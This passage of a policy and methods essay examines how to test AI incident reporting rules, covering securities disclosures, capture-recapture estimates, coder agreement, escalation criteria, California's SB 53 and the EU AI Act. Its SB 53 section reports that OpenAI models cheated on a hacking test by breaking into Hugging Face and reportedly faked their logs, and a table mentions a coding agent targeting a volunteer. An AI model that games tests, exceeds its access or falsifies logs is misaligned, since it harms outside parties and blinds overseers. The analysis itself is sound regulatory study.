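The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that companies did describe tended to have cost a lot of money or led to legal action. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its automated-car company. The filings did not specifically mention any of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or any of its 57 errors by generative AI.

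The search seems to have been thorough. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific mention and found nothing they had missed. That result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

This doesn't show that the companies broke the law. They must tell investors what is material, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's mistake may not matter to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in the disclosure of actual incidents. Using risk warnings as a record of outcomes would therefore measure how companies write their filings rather than what their AI systems did.

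The study shows how few of the database's incidents appear in the filings, but it cannot show how many incidents are missing from the database. To find that out, someone would have to start from a different record, such as hospital files or insurance claims, and look for its incidents in the database.

### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can estimate the total number of AI incidents, including unrecorded ones, from the share of incidents in one database that also appear in another.

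Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The second list contains 60 of the first list's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, then its 150 entries are 30% of the total:

total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 of the estimated 500 are on neither list. Because chance affects the overlap, the total is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 420 to 580.

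The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition, and that the tester can recognise an incident that appears on both. It also assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Incident databases that draw on the news will usually violate this last assumption. Suppose 2,000 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 500 of them. Two databases draw their entries independently from those 500. The first includes 40% of them and the second 30%, so 60 incidents appear in both, and the estimate is again 500. This is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it omits the 1,500 that newspapers didn't cover.

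The error grows when some stories are more prominent than others. Suppose that 100 of the 500 stories were so prominent that each database had an 80% chance of including each one. If the lists still contain 200 and 150 incidents, they will share about 85, and the estimate falls to 353.

| Invented case | Shared incidents | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists that can find any incident | 60 | 500 | 500 |
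| Both lists draw on news coverage | 60 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Both draw on news, and favour famous cases | 85 | 353 | 2,000 |
| Independent lists, but the tester overlooks 20 matches | 40 | 750 | 500 |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on journalism, so an estimate from that pair would probably be too low. Pairing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be useless because every incident in the tracker comes from the database. The formula would return the database's total, as if no incidents were missing.

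The estimate can also be too high. If people who complain to a regulator are less likely to contact a journalist, the two lists will share too few incidents. The best second list comes from a different reporting route. For automated cars, a tester could compare company crash reports with police records. A third list would help show whether two of the sources depend on each other, but adding lists cannot account for incidents that none of them could contain.

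### Turning reports into data

Before a tester can calculate anything, someone has to code each report, which means reading it and deciding what kind of system it concerns, how bad the harm was and whether a given standard applies. Two careful people often code the same report differently, so in double coding, two people work independently and then compare their answers.

Simple percentages make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders each label ten of 100 incidents as severe, and agree on only five of these. They also agree that 85 are not severe, so they agree 90% of the time. But coders who handed out ten severe labels each at random would agree on about 82% of incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

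kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review their work and check a random selection before publication. This process has covered only some of the database's entries. Of the 307 incidents in the securities study, 40 had enough information from CSET to determine their severity.

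The overall kappa can be high even when coders disagree about one category. In the securities study, a second coder reclassified 68 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.73, which most researchers would accept, but the kappa was about zero for incidents mentioned only through a lawsuit or investigation. The first round of coding had put three incidents in that category, and the second coder put none of them there. Chincholikar and Chawla therefore based their main result on the four specific descriptions and treated the total of seven as an upper bound.

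Agreement was weaker still on questions that matter for testing AI standards. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Anyone who uses such labels to calculate the Act's coverage should repeat the calculation with each reviewer's labels, since the result may depend on who classified the incidents.

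MIT then compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Four models did worse than chance on the Act's risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five sets of labels. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because MIT wrote the clarifications after studying the models' mistakes on the same ten incidents. With so few incidents, one changed answer can also move a score by ten percentage points. MIT plans to check future versions on incidents it has held back.

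Much larger samples exist for ordinary road crashes. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a model called Jev to read police officers' accounts of crashes in Texas. For each question, such as whether the account mentions a phone, Jev returns a probability rather than text. Rafe and Das coded 195,857 accounts for about $30, then compared a sample with 2,416 human judgments, each about one question and one account.

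Jev ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were a poor basis for counting them. They averaged 4.8%, whereas the true share of positive answers was 2.7%. Over 100,000 judgments, adding up the probabilities would give 4,800 cases instead of 2,700. One reason is that Jev never returned a probability below 1%. If only 100 of 100,000 accounts mention a pregnant person, the probabilities would still add up to at least 1,000. An analyst who used the probabilities only to decide which accounts to read first would not notice the problem.

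The remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities on human judgments. Rafe and Das fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For all questions together, *a* was −0.82 and *b* was 1.63. With these values, a stated 1% becomes about 0.02%, 50% becomes 31% and 90% becomes 94%. The order of the cases stays the same. On accounts the researchers had kept out of the fitting, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7.

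Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with the human judgments more often than Jev did, but its probabilities also needed correction. GPT-5.6 Sol gave well-calibrated probabilities but missed more of the cases. A tester therefore has to check ranking and calibration separately for each model.

The accounts also revealed cases missing from the official data. Texas officers fill in fixed fields and write a description of each crash. In the fixed fields, they attribute 732 injury or fatal crashes a year to phone use. Using recalibrated probabilities, Rafe and Das estimated that the descriptions add another 1,334. Human coders checked a sample of crashes in which Jev had found phone use that was not recorded in the fixed field, and they confirmed 90%. The coders were checking what officers wrote, so their agreement does not establish that the drivers were using phones.

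Recalibration requires enough positive examples, and five of the 16 yes-or-no questions had fewer than the 20 that the researchers wanted for a separate correction. It also cannot recover information that a model missed. Jev found only 54% of the accounts that described a vehicle defect, and a separate correction for that question did not reduce the error. Anyone using this method to find crashes caused by a faulty automated system would first need to test its accuracy on that question.

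## Running past incidents through reporting and escalation rules

One of the simplest uses for a set of recorded incidents, even an incomplete one, is to test reporting triggers and escalation rules retrospectively. Escalation rules specify when an authority should pass an incident further up, for example to other governments. Triggers and escalation rules both consist of conditions, or gates, that an incident either passes or does not, so a tester can apply them to old cases without waiting for new ones.

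### The steps of a retrospective test

1. Write down what each party knew at each date, from documents of the time where possible.
2. Apply the gates in the rule's own order, using only the facts known on that date.
3. Record the gate at which the case stops, or the date on which the rule fires.
4. Change one fact at a time and repeat, to find which facts flip the verdict.

Suppose a rule requires a company to report an event if its AI system contributed to it and someone was seriously injured. On 3 March a patient collapses after taking ten times the right dose of a drug. Nobody knows where the patient got the figure, so nobody can tell that an AI system contributed, and the rule doesn't yet lead to a report. On 20 March the family finds the wrong dose in a chatbot conversation, which triggers the duty to report. A tester who read only the finished file would record that the duty was triggered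 on the day of the collapse, 17 days too early.

If a pharmacist had instead noticed the dose and refused to fill the prescription, the chatbot would have made the same mistake, but the case would not have met the second condition and the company would not have had to report it. Whether the company has to report a mistake under this rule depends as much on the pharmacist as on the chatbot.

Before the test begins, someone other than the tester should decide which events the rule ought to catch. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to choose those events to match the rule's results.

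### Ten incidents and an eight-part rule

According to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, nobody had previously checked AI escalation criteria against real incidents. They wrote their own rule for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on older rules for epidemics, banking, aviation and nuclear accidents. They began with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria:

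1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if no harm has yet occurred.
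4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 (severe) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each case ends in one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A discarded case might still deserve a national authority's attention.

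For each incident, the researchers asked whether it would have triggered the rule, at which gate, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details such as how many countries were affected, what data was available from developers, and how vulnerable the victims were.

| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
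| Thousands of people use Grok to make sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targets a volunteer who rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign, without severe harm |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
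| An army reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly does not tell the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and hard to reverse |
| A Russian-linked network plants propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Linked, cross-border and hard to reverse |

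The rule worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. Grouping also made a clear difference, because no single chatbot conversation or fake image would have reached the severity gate, but the researchers could assess thousands of them as one case.

The school-shooting case shows how strongly the order of the gates affects the result. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly failed to escalate them. Because the chatbot had not caused the attack, the case stopped at the first gate and never reached the near-miss criterion. That result makes sense if the rule is meant to catch harm that AI causes, but not if it is meant to make companies pass on warnings.

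### How much ten cases can prove

The rule escalated five of the ten cases, but its sensitivity is unknown because no outsider had decided which cases it should catch. Its sensitivity would be 50% if all ten incidents called for an international response, but 100% (seven out of seven) if the three discards were correct and an alert counts as a catch.

Even the simple share is very uncertain. For five cases out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. That calculation assumes a random sample, but Gomez and colleagues picked the cases to cover particular kinds of risk. Two of the cases also overlap, because the network that planted propaganda in training data is part of the Russian campaign cluster.

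Some verdicts are hard to reproduce from the written rule. The severity gate requires level 4, but Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category when they applied the scale's numbers. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine them. The researchers escalated both cases because the total harm was plainly severe. An official who followed the scale literally would probably have issued alerts instead, which would change the tally to three escalations, four alerts and three discards.

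The espionage case raises a similar doubt, since hacking is not among the listed conditions for immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. Having two assessors code each incident independently would show how often they disagree.

The sample also contains no ordinary events, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, so it can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. A useful estimate would require many such events. Even if a tester ran 100 of them through the rule and none triggered it, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate would extend to 3.6%. For an authority that hears of 10,000 ordinary events a year, that could mean up to 360 needless escalations.

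### Why existing laws may miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues infer from their cases four reasons why the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 probably miss incidents. They compared the wording of the laws with the difficulties they had applying their own rule. They did not run the ten cases through either law, so the four reasons are untested hypotheses.

Both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer may discover that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI incident this way only if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

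The laws also judge incidents one at a time. At the peak of the Grok episode, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. By contrast, DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, already requires banks to combine incidents that share a root cause.

Developers also cannot easily tell whether they have crossed some thresholds. One part of the AI Act's definition covers "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply it, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what violates each one, and work out how a violation would appear in its data. SB 53's main thresholds, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, are much clearer, but so high that a breach harming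 10,000 users could fall below both.

Finally, the laws assume that an incident begins on a particular date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule would be triggered either permanently or never, depending on whether it counted this as an incident. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose triggers based on abnormal changes in the rate. Some of these users would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so the 500,000 is not a count of people it harmed.

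Better triggers alone would not have caught everything in the sample. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that even complete data from every AI developer would have revealed the pattern.

### The Hugging Face incident under California law

SB 53 had an unplanned test less than seven months after it took effect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers.

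The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. OpenAI later said its models had also accessed four accounts on other services.

At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anyone can check that claim with a retrospective test, starting with the dates.

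| Date in 2026 | What was known |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has compromised its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | The California official gives the state's verdict |
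| Late August | Outside investigators report that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert, and Mission Local describes the activity in May and the investigators' report. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so it remains unclear what the company understood in June.

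That uncertainty would affect the deadline if the law applied. A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. Counting from the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, nine days before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Counting from the announcement, it would have been 5 August. A tester would have to decide whether staff can discover an incident before they understand it.

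The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and an event has to meet only one.

| Limb | Central words of the statute | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if death or injury follows | Not met |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not met |
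| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Not met, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Open to argument |

The clause on model weights does not apply, because there is no report that anyone took or altered a frontier model's weights and no report of an injury. Even if the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the clause would not apply unless someone had been hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protection has a slightly wider definition that also counts damage to property. Gomez and colleagues quote that wider definition when they criticise the law, so the reporting duty is even narrower than their criticism implies.

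The type of conduct fits the statute's catastrophe provision well. The statute's list includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But the harm is too small to qualify, because the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion.

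The finding on loss of control would have changed most easily. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, so one injured person would probably have made the incident reportable. Even $900 million in property damage would not have made it reportable on this ground.

This harm requirement was a political choice. In September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the ways amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. Without the words about death and injury, the loss-of-control category would very likely have covered the Hugging Face incident.

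Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone suffers harm. If the agents faked their logs to hide their activity from OpenAI, they appear to meet its central condition. But the statute excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so whether the exclusion applies depends on whether "this behavior" means only deceiving the developer or also covers hacking and the concealment that is part of it.

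The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute gives no way to measure that. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which favours reporting, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage, which weighs against it. The official's quoted remark does not show how the state read this limb, and the account of the faked logs came out after the hearing. A careful tester would record the incident as clearly outside three limbs and undecided on the fourth.

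The emergency provision barely widens the law's reach. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident, so the provision mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The hijacking was apparently the dormant wiki incident that OpenAI reported to the European Commission. If so, OpenAI did not have to report in California an incident that it reported in Europe.

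### The same incident under the European definition

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or minimum cost, so a single death can qualify.

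The Hugging Face incident fails the first condition because nobody was hurt. It probably fails the second too, since there is no report of irreversible disruption, and a site for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The other two are harder to decide. When The Record described the breach, Hugging Face was still checking whether it had affected customers' or partners' data. Exposure of personal data could violate European data protection law and might satisfy the fundamental-rights condition. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether copying private datasets is "serious harm to property".

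Europe's definition therefore has a lower threshold than the catastrophe part of California's, but it is less clear where that threshold lies. A company worried about penalties may report a borderline event to be safe, as OpenAI perhaps did with the wiki, while another may decide that the definition does not cover it. The number of European reports could depend on companies' legal advice as well as on how their systems behave.

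### Should the threshold be high?

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by telling Mission Local that it was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A high threshold keeps officials from spending time on trivial reports. It also gives companies legal certainty, which matters because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

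The strength of the first argument depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose developers notice 10,000 unusual events in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A trigger that requires actual harm catches two of the 20 and raises no false alarms. A broader trigger catches 16 but also fires on 5% of the other 9,980 events, so officials must read 515 reports, only 3% of which concern dangerous events. If its false alarm rate were 0.5%, they would read 66 reports, and about a quarter would concern dangerous events. The broader trigger looks wasteful at the higher rate but worthwhile at the lower one, and no published test of AI incident rules has measured which rate is more realistic.

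The law's purpose weighs against this. When the California State Legislature passed it, they found that timely reports let the government monitor and respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A model that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems is evidence of such a capability. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If a report is required only after someone dies, the government will get little evidence while there is still time to use it.

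Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but after the incident it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

A threshold can be both low and precise, which weakens the argument that legal certainty requires a high one. DORA's criteria for banks and other financial firms include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check each of these from its own records. SB 53 sets very high figures for catastrophes but none for deception, so its demanding thresholds still left room for dispute when a real case arose.

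A state could also keep its compulsory threshold high and collect lesser events through voluntary reports, as Gailmard and colleagues advise. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and distinguished two purposes of reporting, learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. One system rarely serves both, because people who expect a fine have a reason to stay silent. American aviation uses several channels, including at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. A study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems, and most of these were presumably minor.

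California already has the beginnings of a second reporting channel. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents confidentially. But the same narrow definition of an incident applies to both groups' reports, and Cal OES is required to review only those from developers.

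## Testing whether compliance goes with fewer failures

A researcher can test a reporting trigger with incident records alone, but testing a process rule also requires data on which organisations complied and on the systems that never failed.

### Compliance judged from incidents alone

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, worked without the second kind of information. They started with 1,365 incidents from a copy of the AI Incident Database and kept 480 after removing those from before 2020 and those involving scams, deliberate misuse or copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports on each incident for signs that someone had followed nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For example, words such as "recall" and "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had followed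 NIST's advice on withdrawing a system.

The software found no evidence of the post-market monitoring in Article 72 of the AI Act (tracking how a system performs after its release) for 77.1% of the incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues drew most attention to the difference between incidents detected by companies' own monitoring and those found by journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders. They classed 87.5% of the 24 incidents detected internally as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the 456 found by outsiders. They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly a cause of it, but warn that better-run companies may simply be the ones that monitor.

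The first figure, 77.1%, may reflect gaps in news coverage more than gaps in monitoring, because a news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice seldom mentions the developer's monitoring plan. The researchers acknowledge that missing documentation can reflect a gap in reporting, and they have yet to compare the software's labels with expert judgments. They also treated missing information differently under each law. Under the AI Act it mostly led to a verdict of non-compliance, but under the GDPR 92.2% of the relevant incidents went into a category called "insufficient evidence". Companies therefore appear to violate the AI Act, while their compliance with the GDPR is unclear, even though the news reports may have omitted just as much about both.

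The sample begins in 2020, but the Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so hardly any company in the sample can have broken Article 72. The article also binds only providers of high-risk systems, yet the percentages cover all 480 incidents. At most, "non-compliant" here means that a company had not voluntarily done what a later law would require of some companies.

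The comparison by detection source has a worse fault, which is that it is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues list the evidence for Article 72 as "detection method + monitoring keywords", so an incident detected by a company's own monitoring already has one of the two signs of compliance. Suppose the software treated internal detection as sufficient, and the keywords appeared by chance in 5% of all reports. Internally detected incidents would then show 100% compliance and the rest 5%, whatever the companies had done. The published figures are close to that. The gap under NIST's framework was much smaller (95.8% against 58.1%), perhaps because those scores depended heavily on whether someone had withdrawn the system.

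### The missing share

Even with perfect coding, the study could not have tested whether monitoring prevents failures, because all 480 systems had failed. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. Its effect is easiest to see with 1,000 invented systems, some of which comply with a rule.

| Invented case | Compliant systems | Failure rate if compliant | Failure rate if not | Share of failures from non-compliant systems |
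|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule does nothing | 200 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Rule protects | 200 | 2% | 5% | 91% |
| Rule does nothing, fewer comply | 90 | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| Rule protects, more comply | 500 | 2% | 5% | 71% |

If non-compliant systems caused 91% of failures, the rule might more than halve the failure rate, or it might be useless and followed by few people. Non-compliant systems caused a smaller share of failures under the protective rule in the last row than under the useless rule in the first.

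The missing number is the share of all systems that comply. If *c* is the share of failures that come from compliant systems, and *s* is the share of all systems that are compliant, then

failure rate of compliant systems / failure rate of the others = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

In the second row, *c* is 4/44 and *s* is 200/1,000, which gives 0.4, or 2% divided by 5%.

The same formula applies to the 77.1% if we ignore the dates and assume, generously, that companies were monitoring the systems in the other 22.9% of incidents. If companies monitor half of all AI systems in use, monitored systems fail at about 0.3 times the rate of the rest, and monitoring looks very effective. If companies monitor 23% of systems, the rates are equal. If they monitor only 10%, monitored systems fail 2.7 times as often. Nobody knows which share is closest to the truth.

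### Designs with a comparison group

A cohort study starts with a list of systems instead of a list of failures. The tester records which systems comply on a given date, follows them all for a year, and compares failures per unit of exposure. For the second row of the table, the tester would find four failures among 200 compliant systems and 40 among the other 800. The ratio of the two rates is 0.4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.1. So even if complying with the rule cuts failures by 60%, a tester who follows 1,000 systems could still be unable to rule out chance.

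When failures are rare, a case-control study takes less work. The tester checks compliance in the 44 systems that failed and in a random sample of 200 that did not. About 41 of the 200 would be compliant. The odds of compliance are then 4 to 40 among the failures and 41 to 159 among the rest, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.39. This is close to the result the tester would get by checking all 1,000 systems instead of 244.

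This design would work with the AI Incident Database, which already records failures. But it also needs evidence of compliance that exists whether or not a system failed. A public register of certificates would provide that evidence, but news reports would not, because journalists rarely write about a hiring tool that works.

A third design, which economists call difference-in-differences, follows organisations through the period in which some of them adopt the standard. Suppose the adopters' failure rate falls from 6% to 4%, while the rate among the others falls from 8% to 7%. The adopters improved by one percentage point more, which the tester credits to the standard. This method cancels out any lasting advantage the adopters had, but it assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption can easily be false, because a firm that adopts the standard after an unusually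 bad year would probably have a better year next time even without it.

The main threat to all three designs is that organisations choose whether to comply. For example, suppose 500 careful firms fail at a rate of 2% and 500 careless firms at 6%, whether or not they comply with the standard. If 160 careful firms and 40 careless ones obtain certificates, certified firms will fail at 2.8% and uncertified firms at 4.3%. The certified firms' failure rate is about a third lower even though the standard prevented no failures.

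A hospital choosing a supplier could sensibly prefer a certified one, because the certified firms are the careful ones. But a law requiring the certificate would not reduce failures, because the careless firms would obtain it and keep failing at a rate of 6%.

Random assignment would solve the problem, but few firms let a researcher decide at random whether they adopt a standard. Such trials are uncommon even in workplace safety, where researchers have run them for decades. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* covers 100 studies: 16 were randomised, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 tracked a series of measurements over time.

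### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are one of the few areas of AI with public lists of both products and recalls, which capture at least some failures. The FDA clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that manufacturers using this route must show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, but don't need prospective evidence that the new one works in patients. Some manufacturers report clinical validation anyway, so comparing devices with and without it tests a rule the FDA could adopt rather than an existing requirement.

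Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty, and whether the FDA had cleared the device before or after the start of 2020, they found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, odds are close to probabilities here, so these devices were nearly three times as likely to be recalled.

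A later study used a similar list of 903 devices, followed until August 2024. In Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the raw figures look much the same:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

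Most of the gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, respectively.

One possible reason is hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. If the combined products also tended to lack clinical studies, their hardware explains some of the raw gap. The statistical method also contributed because it pulls weak effects towards zero, which is prudent with 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics to consider.

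But the adjustment may also have removed part of the effect that the researchers were looking for. The model adjusted for problems reported after a device went on sale, such as users operating it in ways the manufacturer had not expected, and a clinical study might prevent recalls by revealing such problems early. A tester can avoid this risk by adjusting only for things that were settled before anyone decided whether to comply, such as the medical specialty.

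I would put the true effect of validation somewhere between the two results, except that nothing guarantees it lies there.

The two studies also cover largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Unvalidated devices probably have more recalls, but it is unclear how many of those recalls a validation requirement would prevent.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because they happen only when someone notices a fault and the company acts on it. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Wider use of these companies' devices could explain the gap just as well, since thousands of hospitals using a product will find more of its faults than a dozen will. Neither study had a count of patients per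 device. Better monitoring could also raise the number of recalls, as it could with recorded incidents.

### The closest relative of ISO/IEC 42001

Management-system standards have a longer record in workplace safety than in AI. OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution published in 1999, required organisations to set up procedures for preventing accidents but did not limit the number of accidents. Its successor, ISO 45001, belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 42001, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* describes as the newest member. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and governments record them, so researchers can make comparisons that are still very difficult for AI.

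The most favourable result comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, as the careful-firm theory predicts.

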